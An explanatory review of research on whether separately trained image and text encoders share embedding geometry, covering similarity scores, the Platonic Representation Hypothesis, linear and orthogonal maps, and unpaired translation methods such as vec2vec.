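# Do independently trained vision and language models share the same geometry?

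## What it means for an image model and a text model to share geometry

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or several thousand of them. This vector is the input's embedding. A model's geometry consists of the distances and similarities among its embeddings. Engineers often train image encoders on images alone and text encoders on text alone, but a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a lawn" still concern the same thing. Researchers therefore ask whether separately trained encoders share a geometry, for example whether the text encoder places two captions close together when the image encoder places their photographs close together.

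### Coordinates and similarities

Training gives embeddings a useful arrangement but no fixed orientation. An encoder starts from random weights, and many training objectives depend only on the distances or dot products between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together about the origin doesn't change these objectives. The 17th number in one model's vectors therefore has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's. The vectors often differ in their number of dimensions too. For example, the language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) produce between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers per input.

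Suppose the image and text encoders both produce two-dimensional vectors of length 1, and each caption's vector is the matching image's vector rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise.

| Item | Image vector | Caption vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| wolf | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| lorry | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. The dog photograph and the dog caption have cosine 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the other two matching pairs also have cosine 0. The wolf photograph and the lorry caption have the same vector, so comparing coordinates would match them with each other and suggest that the encoders have nothing in common.

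Among the images, dog and wolf have similarity 0.96, dog and lorry 0.28, and wolf and lorry 0. The similarities among the captions are the same. The rotation changed every coordinate but none of these similarities, because rotations and reflections, together called orthogonal maps, preserve dot products and distances. Conversely, if two sets of vectors have identical tables of dot products, some orthogonal map carries one set onto the other. If the sets have different dimensions, the vectors with fewer coordinates must first be padded with zeros.

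The raw vectors of real encoders also can't be compared reliably, even when both encoders read text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same passages to pairs of text models and computed the cosine similarity between the raw vectors. For most pairs, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04, but three of the models had averages of 0.38 to 0.68 with one another. Separate training therefore doesn't always make the coordinates completely unrelated, but it does make them unsafe to compare.

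An image encoder and a text encoder cannot take the same input, so researchers compare them using paired data, such as images and their captions. They compute one table of similarities among the images and another among the captions, with the rows in the same order, and then compare the tables. Even this simple measurement therefore requires known pairs, although neither encoder was trained on them.

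### Two scores and how to read them

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the tables in full. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Let X hold the image embeddings, one row for each of n images, and let Y hold the caption embeddings in the same order. The tables of dot products are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

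HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts averages, so that a constant offset in either table has no effect, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, amounts to multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of scale. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each taken as one long vector. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and in the example above it is 1.

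CKA doesn't change under rotation but can change under stretching, and Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. A score unaffected by every invertible linear map would be useless for wide networks, because it would be the same for any two representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) measured a CKA of 0.72 between the image encoder DINOv2 and a text encoder on 5,000 captioned photographs. The score depends on which caption belongs to which picture. It fell to 0.46 when they shuffled a fifth of the pairs and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them.

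The other common score, mutual k-NN, looks only at near neighbours. For each item i, take the k images most similar to image i and call the set of their row numbers Aᵢ. Take the k captions most similar to caption i and call that set Bᵢ. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Mutual k-NN ignores how far away the neighbours are and anything outside the two sets of neighbours. Two models can give each item the same neighbours but at different distances, in which case mutual k-NN will be high but CKA may not be.

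A typical score can look impressive compared with chance and negligible compared with the scores of two models of the same modality, so both comparisons matter. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, with k = 10 and 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. On average, an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have 1.35 items in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that unrelated embeddings score k/(n − 1) on average. Here that is 10/1,023, or about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten, so the observed overlap is about fourteen times chance. But on Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues found a best score of 0.143 between an image encoder and a language model, against 0.538 between two image encoders and about 0.5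 between two language models.

Gröger and colleagues also identified two biases in raw scores. The first is that CKA gives unrelated embeddings a score above zero, and this chance level grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples, so wider models look more alike than they are. The chance level of mutual k-NN does not depend on width. The second bias affects both scores and comes from comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting only the best match. The maximum of many noisy values tends to be high, and deeper networks supply more values. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, including the search over layers, and count only similarity that exceeds the shuffled results.

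### How much language an image encoder has already met

A high score between an image encoder and a text encoder is surprising only if the image encoder did not learn from words. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) rank three image encoders by their exposure to language during training, which the paper calls linguistic supervision.

BEiT had no language supervision. It learned by predicting the contents of hidden parts of images. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, also learned from images alone, by matching its own outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, receive some language supervision. Merullo and colleagues used one called NF-ResNet50. Such a network never reads a sentence, but it learns to sort pictures into classes taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like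 hierarchy of words, and this pushes it to separate hippos from elephants because English has separate nouns for them. CLIP received the most language supervision of these models. It trained on 400 million images with their captions, learning to place each image close to its own caption in a common space.

CLIP's agreement with another text model is weak evidence that vision and language arrive at the same geometry independently, because CLIP's training captions may have produced the agreement. Captions can't directly explain any agreement between text models and BEiT or DINOv2, so these encoders matter more for claims about independent training. Labels make a measurable difference even without captions. Maniparambil and colleagues found that, among encoders trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set, every one trained with labels had a higher CKA with text than every one trained without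 them.

Language can influence an image model trained without text through the choice of training images. DINOv2's 142 million training images were collected automatically and without text annotations, as *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes, but the process started from curated seed images, including ImageNet's. Roughly 100 million of the images were included because they resembled ImageNet images, according to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). The version of BEiT that Merullo and colleagues used was also trained on ImageNet images. Neither model was trained on text, but the nouns people used to assemble ImageNet had some influence on the images in both training sets. It is hard to tell how much this contributes to the measured agreement.

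### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of why the geometries should agree. Huh and colleagues conjecture that neural networks, whatever their objectives, data and modality, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and larger models with more varied training supposedly recover more of the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues expect this because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

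Their test across modalities used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image encoders ranged in language supervision from none (DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, which, like BEiT, is trained to fill in hidden parts of images) to class labels (ImageNet classifiers) to captions (CLIP). For each pair of models, they computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 between all layers and kept the highest value. They had first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They defend the switch by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

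Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the image encoders, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image encoders also agreed more with language models. Larger models generally predict text better, so agreement also rose with size, though later tests cast doubt on how far this trend extends to newer models. CLIP scored highest, as expected given its training on captions, and lost some of that agreement after further training on ImageNet classification. A separate experiment compared 78 image models with one another and found that the more capable ones were more alike. Because it included only image models, it doesn't support the claim about images and text.

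The theoretical argument models the world as a series of events, each with exactly one image and one caption. If an encoder is trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random, then under mild conditions the dot product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. The events determine these frequencies, so they are the same for images and captions, and an image encoder and a text encoder trained this way learn the same pairwise similarities.

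*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) has since proved a related theorem for a family of encoders that learn by giving similar embeddings to two views of one scene. In an idealised world, separately trained encoders of this kind learn the same embedding, except that each may rotate it, as in the example of the dog, the wolf and the lorry. This holds if their training pairs link the same states of the world and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. If the training pairs differ between the two modalities, the paper gives only a bound on how far apart the embeddings can be.

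Huh and colleagues point out that real captions do not satisfy the assumption of one image and one caption per event. Words cannot fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models cannot reach the same representation from different information. Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement will rise only up to a cap, which depends on how much information the image and the text share and on the capacity of each model, and they leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They also leave open whether the gap between their best score of about 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is noise or a major difference that nobody has explained.

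### Three claims of rising strength

"Vision and language models share the same geometry" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

1. **The geometries are similar.** CKA and mutual k-NN test this claim directly. The researcher already knows which caption goes with which image and only checks whether the two tables agree.

2. **A simple map between the two spaces can be learned from pairs.** Here the agreement has to be good enough to use on new images. Merullo and colleagues fitted a linear map, which may stretch the space as well as turn it, so their success does not require that distances match. An orthogonal map is a stricter test. It also needs few examples in the ideal case: Balestriero and LeCun show that k pairs in general position fix a rotation in k dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the dog and the wolf would suffice,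 and the lorry would follow.

3. **The map can be found without pairs.** Now the geometry itself has to reveal which caption belongs to which image. In the example it does. Only the dog takes part in both the similarity of 0.96 and the similarity of 0.28, so anyone holding the two unlabelled tables could identify it, and then the others. Had all three similarities been equal, six matchings would have fitted equally well.

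Jha and colleagues proposed this last claim, the strong Platonic hypothesis, for models of the same modality and tested it on text. Finding a map between images and text is harder because the two tables agree only roughly. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) still found orthogonal maps from image embeddings to text embeddings without using any image-text pairs. These maps were accurate enough to recover broad categories but not the exact caption of an image.

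## The case from paired examples: linear maps and caption matching

If image and text encoders arrange things in similar ways, a simple map learned from captioned images should carry the content of a new image into a language model. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a method called LiMBeR ("linearly mapping between representation spaces").

### One matrix between an image encoder and GPT-J

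The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and learned from text alone. GPT-J normally receives text as a sequence of vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. LiMBeR puts vectors made from an image at the start of this sequence. BEiT, for example, produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers per image, and a single matrix converts each one into a vector of 4,096 numbers. GPT-J then receives these 196 vectors, which don't correspond to actual words, followed by the phrase "A picture of", and continues the text.

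Merullo and colleagues froze both networks and trained only the matrix, so that GPT-J would predict the captions in Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. Training took 15,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or roughly ten passes through the collection.

They scored the resulting captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and weights informative words more heavily. COCO consists of everyday photographs, and NoCaps includes kinds of objects that COCO lacks.

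| Image encoder | Language in its training | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| BEiT, random weights | none | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| BEiT | none | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| NF-ResNet50 | class labels | 36.2 | 28.5 |
| BEiT, further trained as a classifier | class labels | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 43.9 |

BEiT learned from images alone, but its captions scored more than four times as high as those from the same network with random weights. Training BEiT further to classify ImageNet images more than doubled its score, bringing it close to CLIP's. The architecture and the source of the images stayed the same, so the gain probably came from the linguistic supervision in the labels.

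Training more than the matrix brought little benefit. Merullo and colleagues trained their own copy of MAGMA, which also tunes the CLIP encoder and adds trainable layers to GPT-J. It scored 47.5 on COCO, while the matrix alone scored 54.9 with the same encoder.

### What reached the language model

Merullo and colleagues generated captions for 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether each caption named the right one, to see what kind of information the matrix transmits. The share that did was 59% with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with BEiT and 0.4% with the random network. BEiT's results varied widely by animal. Its captions named 85% of the horses and 77% of the zebras, but none of the giant pandas or polar bears.

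Merullo and colleagues argue that BEiT's wrong answers are near misses. Their main measure is how close the wrong animal is to the right one in WordNet's hierarchy, where 1 means identical. BEiT's mistakes average 0.80, about the same as those of the other two trained encoders. But all 50 animals on the list are mammals and lie close together in the hierarchy, so even an animal picked at random scores 0.76, which makes this measure weak evidence for their claim.

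Comparing the animals' properties, such as stripes or claws, gives more convincing evidence. BEiT's captions average 0.89, against 0.71 for random picks. Correct answers account for only part of this average. BEiT's captions never named a blue whale, but the animals they named instead scored 1.00 for matching the blue whale's properties, against 0.42 for random picks.

BEiT did worse at answering questions about images. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% of questions correctly with BEiT's vectors and 37.0% with no image. Results varied by question type. BEiT's vectors helped with "what sport is" (36.6% against 22.0%) and "what room is" (24.0% against 15.0%) but hurt accuracy on "how many" (18.8% against 33.6%). Some visual information got through, but something about the added vectors also disrupted the answers. The number of vectors may be part of the reason, since Merullo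 and colleagues did not hold it constant. CLIP, which supplies 144 vectors per image, also did badly on counting, while NF-ResNet50, which supplies two, did not.

### Why good captions do not establish a shared geometry

The controls with random weights used the same training procedure and matrices of the same size. Their low scores show that GPT-J cannot reach BEiT's scores by guessing what photographs usually show, and that a matrix of this size (1,024 × 4,096 for BEiT, or about 4.2 million weights) cannot make up for useless image features.

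The controls do not show that the trained encoders arrange things as GPT-J does, because the matrix can stretch the space. Stretching BEiT's vectors a hundredfold in some directions would greatly change their geometry, but a new matrix could undo the change and produce the same captions.

The matrix could also work like a dictionary that pairs each object with a word. A linear map can send up to 1,024 linearly independent BEiT vectors to any targets. If BEiT represents horses and zebras in sufficiently different directions, training can map each direction to an input that makes GPT-J produce the right word, however GPT-J arranges those words. This fits a check by Merullo and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings and found that the objects a classifier could recognise were generally the ones that appeared in the captions.

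They also compared the geometries directly, using captioned COCO photographs of ten kinds of animal. The similarities among GPT-J's caption vectors correlated very weakly with the similarities among the image embeddings. This may be because GPT-J's vector for the last token of a caption summarizes the caption poorly. But the map worked despite the weak correlation.

GPT-J can also add details that the image encoder never supplied. Merullo and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a beach and then mentions a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues tested a related effect in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. Like Merullo and colleagues, they trained only the map between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The language models supplied the broader categories to which pictured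 objects belong, even when the researchers withheld all evidence of those categories from the training examples. A correct word in a caption may therefore come from the language model's knowledge of how concepts relate rather than from the image embedding.

### Matching captions by their similarities

Maniparambil and colleagues used the geometry itself. Their task starts with 500 images and their 500 captions in shuffled order, and the aim is to restore the order. The text encoder learned from text alone and turns each caption into one embedding. The method looks for the order that makes the table of similarities among the images agree best with the table among the captions, as measured by CKA. In symbols, it looks for the order σ that maximises

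Σᵢⱼ K̄[σ(i), σ(j)] × L̄[i, j]

where K̄ and L̄ are the centred and rescaled tables for images and captions. This is a quadratic assignment problem, and no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best order. Maniparambil and colleagues make it easier by adding 320 correctly matched pairs, called seeds, which the search keeps in place. Each unmatched image then has 320 similarities to known images, and its caption should have a similar set of similarities to the known captions.

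The full results of their shuffling experiment show why seeds help. The last column below is a simple prediction based on s, the share of pairs that are wrong. An entry in one table lines up with the correct entry in the other only when both of its items are correctly paired, which is true of about (1 − s)² of the entries.

| Share of pairs shuffled | Measured CKA | 0.72 × (1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|
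| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

CKA rises steeply near the correct order but is almost flat when most pairs are wrong, so it gives little guidance to a search that starts from a random order.

Maniparambil and colleagues also propose a version called local CKA that handles one image at a time. It adds the image and a candidate caption to the seeds, computes the CKA of the enlarged set, repeats this for every caption, and chooses the caption with the highest score. They used it to classify images from 100 ImageNet classes, with text about each class in place of captions. The table compares both versions with linear regression, which uses 320 pairs to fit a matrix that maps image embeddings to text embeddings.

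| Image encoder | COCO matching: seeded search | COCO matching: regression | ImageNet-100: local CKA | ImageNet-100: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 66.0% | 45.1% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| ConvNeXt (trained on class labels) | 66.1% | 31.3% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| CLIP's image encoder | 72.3% | 42.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% |

A random order would match one caption in 500 on average, or 0.2%, so DINOv2's 66.0% is strong evidence that the geometries agree well enough to be useful. CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together, reached 97.1% on COCO and 86.1% on ImageNet-100. DINOv2 still reached 57.7% with seeds from COCO and images from NoCaps, so the seeds don't have to come from the same collection as the images to be matched.

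The seeded search's advantage over regression on COCO comes partly from the set-up. Maniparambil and colleagues chose seeds for the search by grouping the images into 320 clusters and taking the most central image from each, but picked the regression's pairs at random. In a separate test, random seeds lowered the search's score from 65.5% to 57.3%, which would still leave it ahead. Regression is also a weak baseline with so few pairs, because DINOv2's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and 320 examples leave most of the matrix undetermined. On ImageNet-100, regression did better with all three encoders, by 1 to 7 points, so comparing similarities is not always the best way to use a small set of pairs.

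The paper describes the method as training-free, and it does leave every network's weights unchanged. But the method relies on 320 already matched pairs. The result shows that we can use the geometries to extend a known correspondence to new items, which is easier than finding the correspondence without any matched pairs.

### How few pairs now suffice

Newer encoders need far fewer pairs than the three million used for LiMBeR. In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) connected the image encoder DINOv3 to the text encoder NV-Embed-v2 using 10,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. The best of three simple linear methods ranked the correct COCO image or caption first 24.2% of the time, averaged over image-to-caption and caption-to-image searches.

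Another of the three methods, Procrustes alignment, reached 21.1%. It can rotate the embeddings and drop some dimensions but can't stretch them. LiMBeR's matrix could stretch the space freely, so the Procrustes result is better evidence that distances agree. Without stretching, Procrustes alignment achieved most of what a free linear map did with these pairs.

SOTAlign itself also uses up to a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts. It first fits a linear map to the known pairs and uses that map to estimate which of these images and texts are similar. It then trains new linear layers to fit the known pairs while staying close to a soft one-to-one matching based on those estimates. This raised the score to 30.3%, compared with an average of 40.5% for a standard method trained on a million pairs.

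Across different amounts of data, SOTAlign matched the standard method's performance with roughly a quarter as many pairs, though both methods failed with only 100 pairs. Roschmann and colleagues also found that mutual k-NN, measured before any alignment, predicted how well a combination of encoders would perform after it, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Concepts missing from the pairs

A map between vision and language representations should extend to concepts absent from its training pairs if the two share a geometry, but not if it works only like a dictionary. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues tested this in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (2026) and found that the map failed on such concepts. They also conclude that no linear map can align the two kinds of representation. They describe the experiments in full in a later paper, *Persistent Representational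 Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026).

The titles refer to vision-language models, which accept both images and text, but most of the components were trained separately. In the smaller experiments, Gideoni and colleagues connected a frozen ImageNet classifier to a frozen GPT-2, much as LiMBeR connects its two networks. In the larger one, they trained LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter system, with an ImageNet classifier in place of its usual CLIP encoder, and also adjusted the language model during training. The findings are therefore relevant to separately trained encoders, but the test is stricter than caption matching because the map has to work for concepts absent from the pairs it was trained on.

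In the smaller experiments, Gideoni and colleagues removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the paired data. Each network could handle these concepts on its own. The combined system named them in 1.2% of test images, compared with 84.0% when the pairs included them. Nonlinear maps, which are more flexible, reached at most about 2%. LLaVA reached 21.5% on a longer list of removed concepts, compared with 87.3% with the full data, though the filter may have missed some examples.

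This is good evidence that these maps depended heavily on seeing each concept in a pair. An adequate linear map may still exist, because the same kind of linear layer reached 84.0% when its training included the missing concepts. Results from SOTAlign suggest that stronger encoders may generalise better. With 10,000 pairs, SOTAlign classified 46.1% of ImageNet images correctly among 1,000 classes, many of which must have been rare or absent in so few pairs. But Roschmann and colleagues did not deliberately remove any classes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

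The claim that no linear map exists rests on a theorem. A linear map can carry one set of concept vectors exactly onto another if and only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. An analogy such as king − queen = man − woman is one such relation. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies, representing each concept in the image models by the average of its vectors over several photographs. The right answer was among the top ten candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every image model.

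Strictly, this counts against an exact map from text to images. A map from images to text, the direction used for captioning, could still exist because it can discard the visual differences that break an analogy. The theorem also concerns exact relations, while real analogies hold only approximately.

Gideoni and colleagues have more direct evidence against a map that preserves all distances. Two COCO photographs of small birds have almost identical captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the similarity between the images is −0.06. Across COCO, image and caption similarities differed about three times as much as the similarities from two text models did. However, this measure doesn't correct for one model giving higher similarities overall. By the same measure, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder differed even more, although both process images.

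Gideoni and colleagues say they falsify a "strong version" of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that "sufficiently powerful models trained in different modalities should converge to equivalent representations". They expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because images and captions contain different information, as Huh and colleagues also pointed out. They accept that weaker versions, in which the representations agree only partly, probably hold. The strong Platonic hypothesis of Jha and colleagues is a different claim, about translation without pairs, which might succeed with representations that are only similar, not equivalent.

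## The strong hypothesis: translation without paired examples

All the maps described so far needed matched examples, from the 320 seeds in the caption-matching search to the three million captioned images used for LiMBeR. Jha and colleagues argue that maps between text models need none. Their strong Platonic hypothesis is that neural networks trained "with the same objective and modality", but on different data and with different architectures, converge to a "universal latent space". They conjecture that this makes it possible to learn a translation between the networks' embeddings without knowing which embeddings correspond.

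The strong hypothesis makes a stronger claim than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but about fewer models. Huh and colleagues expect the distances between items in vision and language models to become more similar as the models grow, but that similarity may not be enough to reveal which items match. Jha and colleagues expect it to be enough, but only for models that share a modality and a training objective. Success with text models therefore supports their hypothesis as stated, but extending it to images and text requires separate evidence.

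### How distances can identify the items

In the earlier example of the dog, the wolf and the lorry, three unequal similarities were enough to identify each item without any known pairs. The items form a triangle with unequal sides, so the lengths of the two sides that meet at a corner identify its item, even if the triangle is turned or flipped.

This reasoning fails when the distances are symmetric. If the dog were equally far from the wolf and the lorry, swapping those two would leave every distance unchanged. Near-symmetry can also cause errors when the encoders agree only roughly. If two sides measure 4.0 and 4.1 and the encoders differ by 0.2, the wrong matching may fit better than the right one. Schnaus and colleagues found a case like this when they aligned two kinds of measurement taken from cells. Four cell lines formed separate groups in both kinds, but in a typical run their method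 swapped two of the groups.

In practice, the two encoders usually process different items, so there is no exact matching to find. The two clouds of points can still have similar overall shapes. Two maps of a country, each marking a different random sample of houses, may share no houses, but anyone could align them by matching the cities and the empty regions. Aligning the clouds in this way works only if the two collections cover similar subjects in similar proportions.

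### How vec2vec translates text embeddings

Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec with a security problem in mind. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings may have neither the original texts nor the encoder that produced the vectors. Vec2vec translates the vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have, where existing tools can extract information from them.

A vector passes through three small neural networks:

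1. An input adapter, one for each encoder, converts the embedding into a vector in a common latent space.
2. A shared network, the same for both encoders, transforms this latent vector.
3. An output adapter, one for each encoder, converts the result into an embedding in that encoder's space.

The input adapters are A₁ and A₂, the shared network is T, and the output adapters are B₁ and B₂. Translation from the first encoder to the second is F₁ = B₂∘T∘A₁, which applies A₁, then T, then B₂. Translation in the other direction is F₂ = B₁∘T∘A₂. The map R₁ = B₁∘T∘A₁ uses the first encoder's adapters for both input and output, and should return the starting vector.

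Training combines four objectives. One of them, the adversarial loss, uses networks called discriminators that learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators do the same for the latent vectors from the two encoders. This makes the clouds of points overlap, but it doesn't determine where each point should go. Cookery texts and sports texts could swap places if the two groups had similar shapes.

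The reconstruction loss penalises the squared distance between R₁(x) and x. The cycle-consistency loss does the same for F₂(F₁(x)) and x, so a vector translated to the other space and back should end where it started. This discourages vec2vec from mapping different texts to the same vector, but it would not penalise a consistent swap of cookery and sport, because translating back would reverse the swap. The last loss, vector space preservation, penalises differences between the dot products among translated embeddings and those in the target space. It is meant to preserve the relations between texts, which should rule out such swaps.

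Jha and colleagues removed components one at a time while translating between the encoders GTE and GTR. The full method identified the right text 91% of the time. Removing any one of vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the latent discriminators reduced this to 0%, as did leaving the training settings untuned.

### How well the translation works

For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues used two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Because both sets came from the same collection, they covered a similar mix of subjects, which makes translation easier.

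They then translated embeddings of new passages and found the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest embedding comes from the same passage. The table gives the range for encoders with different backbones, meaning they were built on different pretrained networks.

| Texts | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
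| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Encoders with the same backbone also scored 99–100% on Natural Questions, but their raw vectors scored as well without translation, so only the results between different backbones are evidence for the hypothesis.

The results on medical records show that the learned translation can lose information that the embeddings contain. GTE and E5 share a backbone, and GTE's vectors matched the right E5 vector 98% of the time before translation but only 54% after it. A translation that captured the full geometry of both spaces should not have lowered this accuracy.

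Jha and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between each translated vector and its target, but this is much less informative than top-1 accuracy. Vec2vec reached an average cosine of 0.87 and a top-1 accuracy of 95% when translating from the encoder Granite to the encoder GTE. An optimal transport baseline, which matches two sets of points as a whole, reached a cosine of 0.85 but a top-1 accuracy of 0%. The baseline's outputs are weighted averages of target embeddings, which can have a high cosine with the correct embedding without identifying it. If two random embeddings in the target space have an average cosine of 0.7, a method that returned the mean of all the embeddings for every text would score about √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

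### Unstable runs and a simpler method

The accuracies in the table come from the best of several training runs, because adversarial training depends heavily on the random starting weights. In a separate test, 14 of 15 runs between related encoders reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data, but only 3 of 15 did so between unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues do not explain how they identified the best run. If they compared accuracies on matched texts, the selection used pairs, and an attacker with only a stolen database could not repeat it.

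Schnaus and colleagues reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders, using 250,000 passages per encoder, a quarter of the original amount. They averaged the results over five runs instead of choosing the best run. They scored each translated vector by the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to it than the right one does, so a perfect translation scores 0% and random guessing averages 50%. vec2vec averaged 41%, and five of the ten pairs were at or near chance.

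Guy Dar's mini-vec2vec (2025), a simpler method, did far better on the same test. It groups the embeddings on each side into clusters, matches the clusters by the similarities among their centres, and uses the matches to fit a linear map. On average, it ranked only 0.03% of wrong candidates ahead of the right one, and 0.24% for its worst pair. The evidence for the strong hypothesis in text models therefore doesn't depend on a lucky run of vec2vec. Mini-vec2vec's success is also more informative about geometry, because a linear map is much less flexible than vec2vec's neural networks.

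### CLIP does not test the hypothesis across modalities

Jha and colleagues also translated between text encoders and CLIP, and suggest from the results that their method could extend to other modalities. But their main test with CLIP compared only text encoders. It again used passages from Natural Questions, and the CLIP embeddings came from its text encoder, which was trained together with an image encoder. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0% between CLIP and GTE, in either direction, to 72% from CLIP to Granite.

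Jha and colleagues also ran a smaller test with images. They embedded 5,000 captions from COCO with Granite, translated the embeddings into CLIP's space, and used them to search CLIP's embeddings of the photographs. The right photograph was among the first 16 results 23% of the time, compared with 75% for CLIP's own text encoder and 0.3% by chance.

The translator trained only on text, so this is a useful way to give a text encoder access to images. It is not evidence that separately trained image and text encoders share a geometry, because CLIP's training had already connected photographs with captions, and vec2vec only had to connect Granite to CLIP's text encoder.

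### Matching classes of images with their names

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested separately trained encoders on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of its images and, separately, the embeddings of several phrases naming it. They then tried to match the ten image averages with the ten text averages using only the distances within each set.

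Their method looks for the order π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖y_π(i) − y_π(j)‖)²

where xᵢ is the average image embedding of class i and y_π(i) is the text embedding matched with it. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. Most of the 32 vision models beat the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2 did best, with up to 80% of classes correct on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the same classes with photographs from ImageNet.

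An approximate search for the best order can fail even when the distances contain enough information to solve the problem. On one CIFAR-10 problem, the best order matched every class correctly, but the local CKA method of Maniparambil and colleagues, run without its usual seeds, averaged 18.5% accuracy.

The averages still depend on some supervision because someone had to sort the photographs into classes, although the matching method never saw the class names. To remove this help, Schnaus and colleagues had an algorithm sort the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, then matched the clusters with the names. DINOv2 then classified 51% of images correctly with one text encoder and 37% with another. For problems with more than ten classes, they used the correct matching to choose sets of classes on which the two models agreed well. Their good results with up to about 40 classes therefore show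 that the method works on some sets of that size, but it may not work on an arbitrary set.

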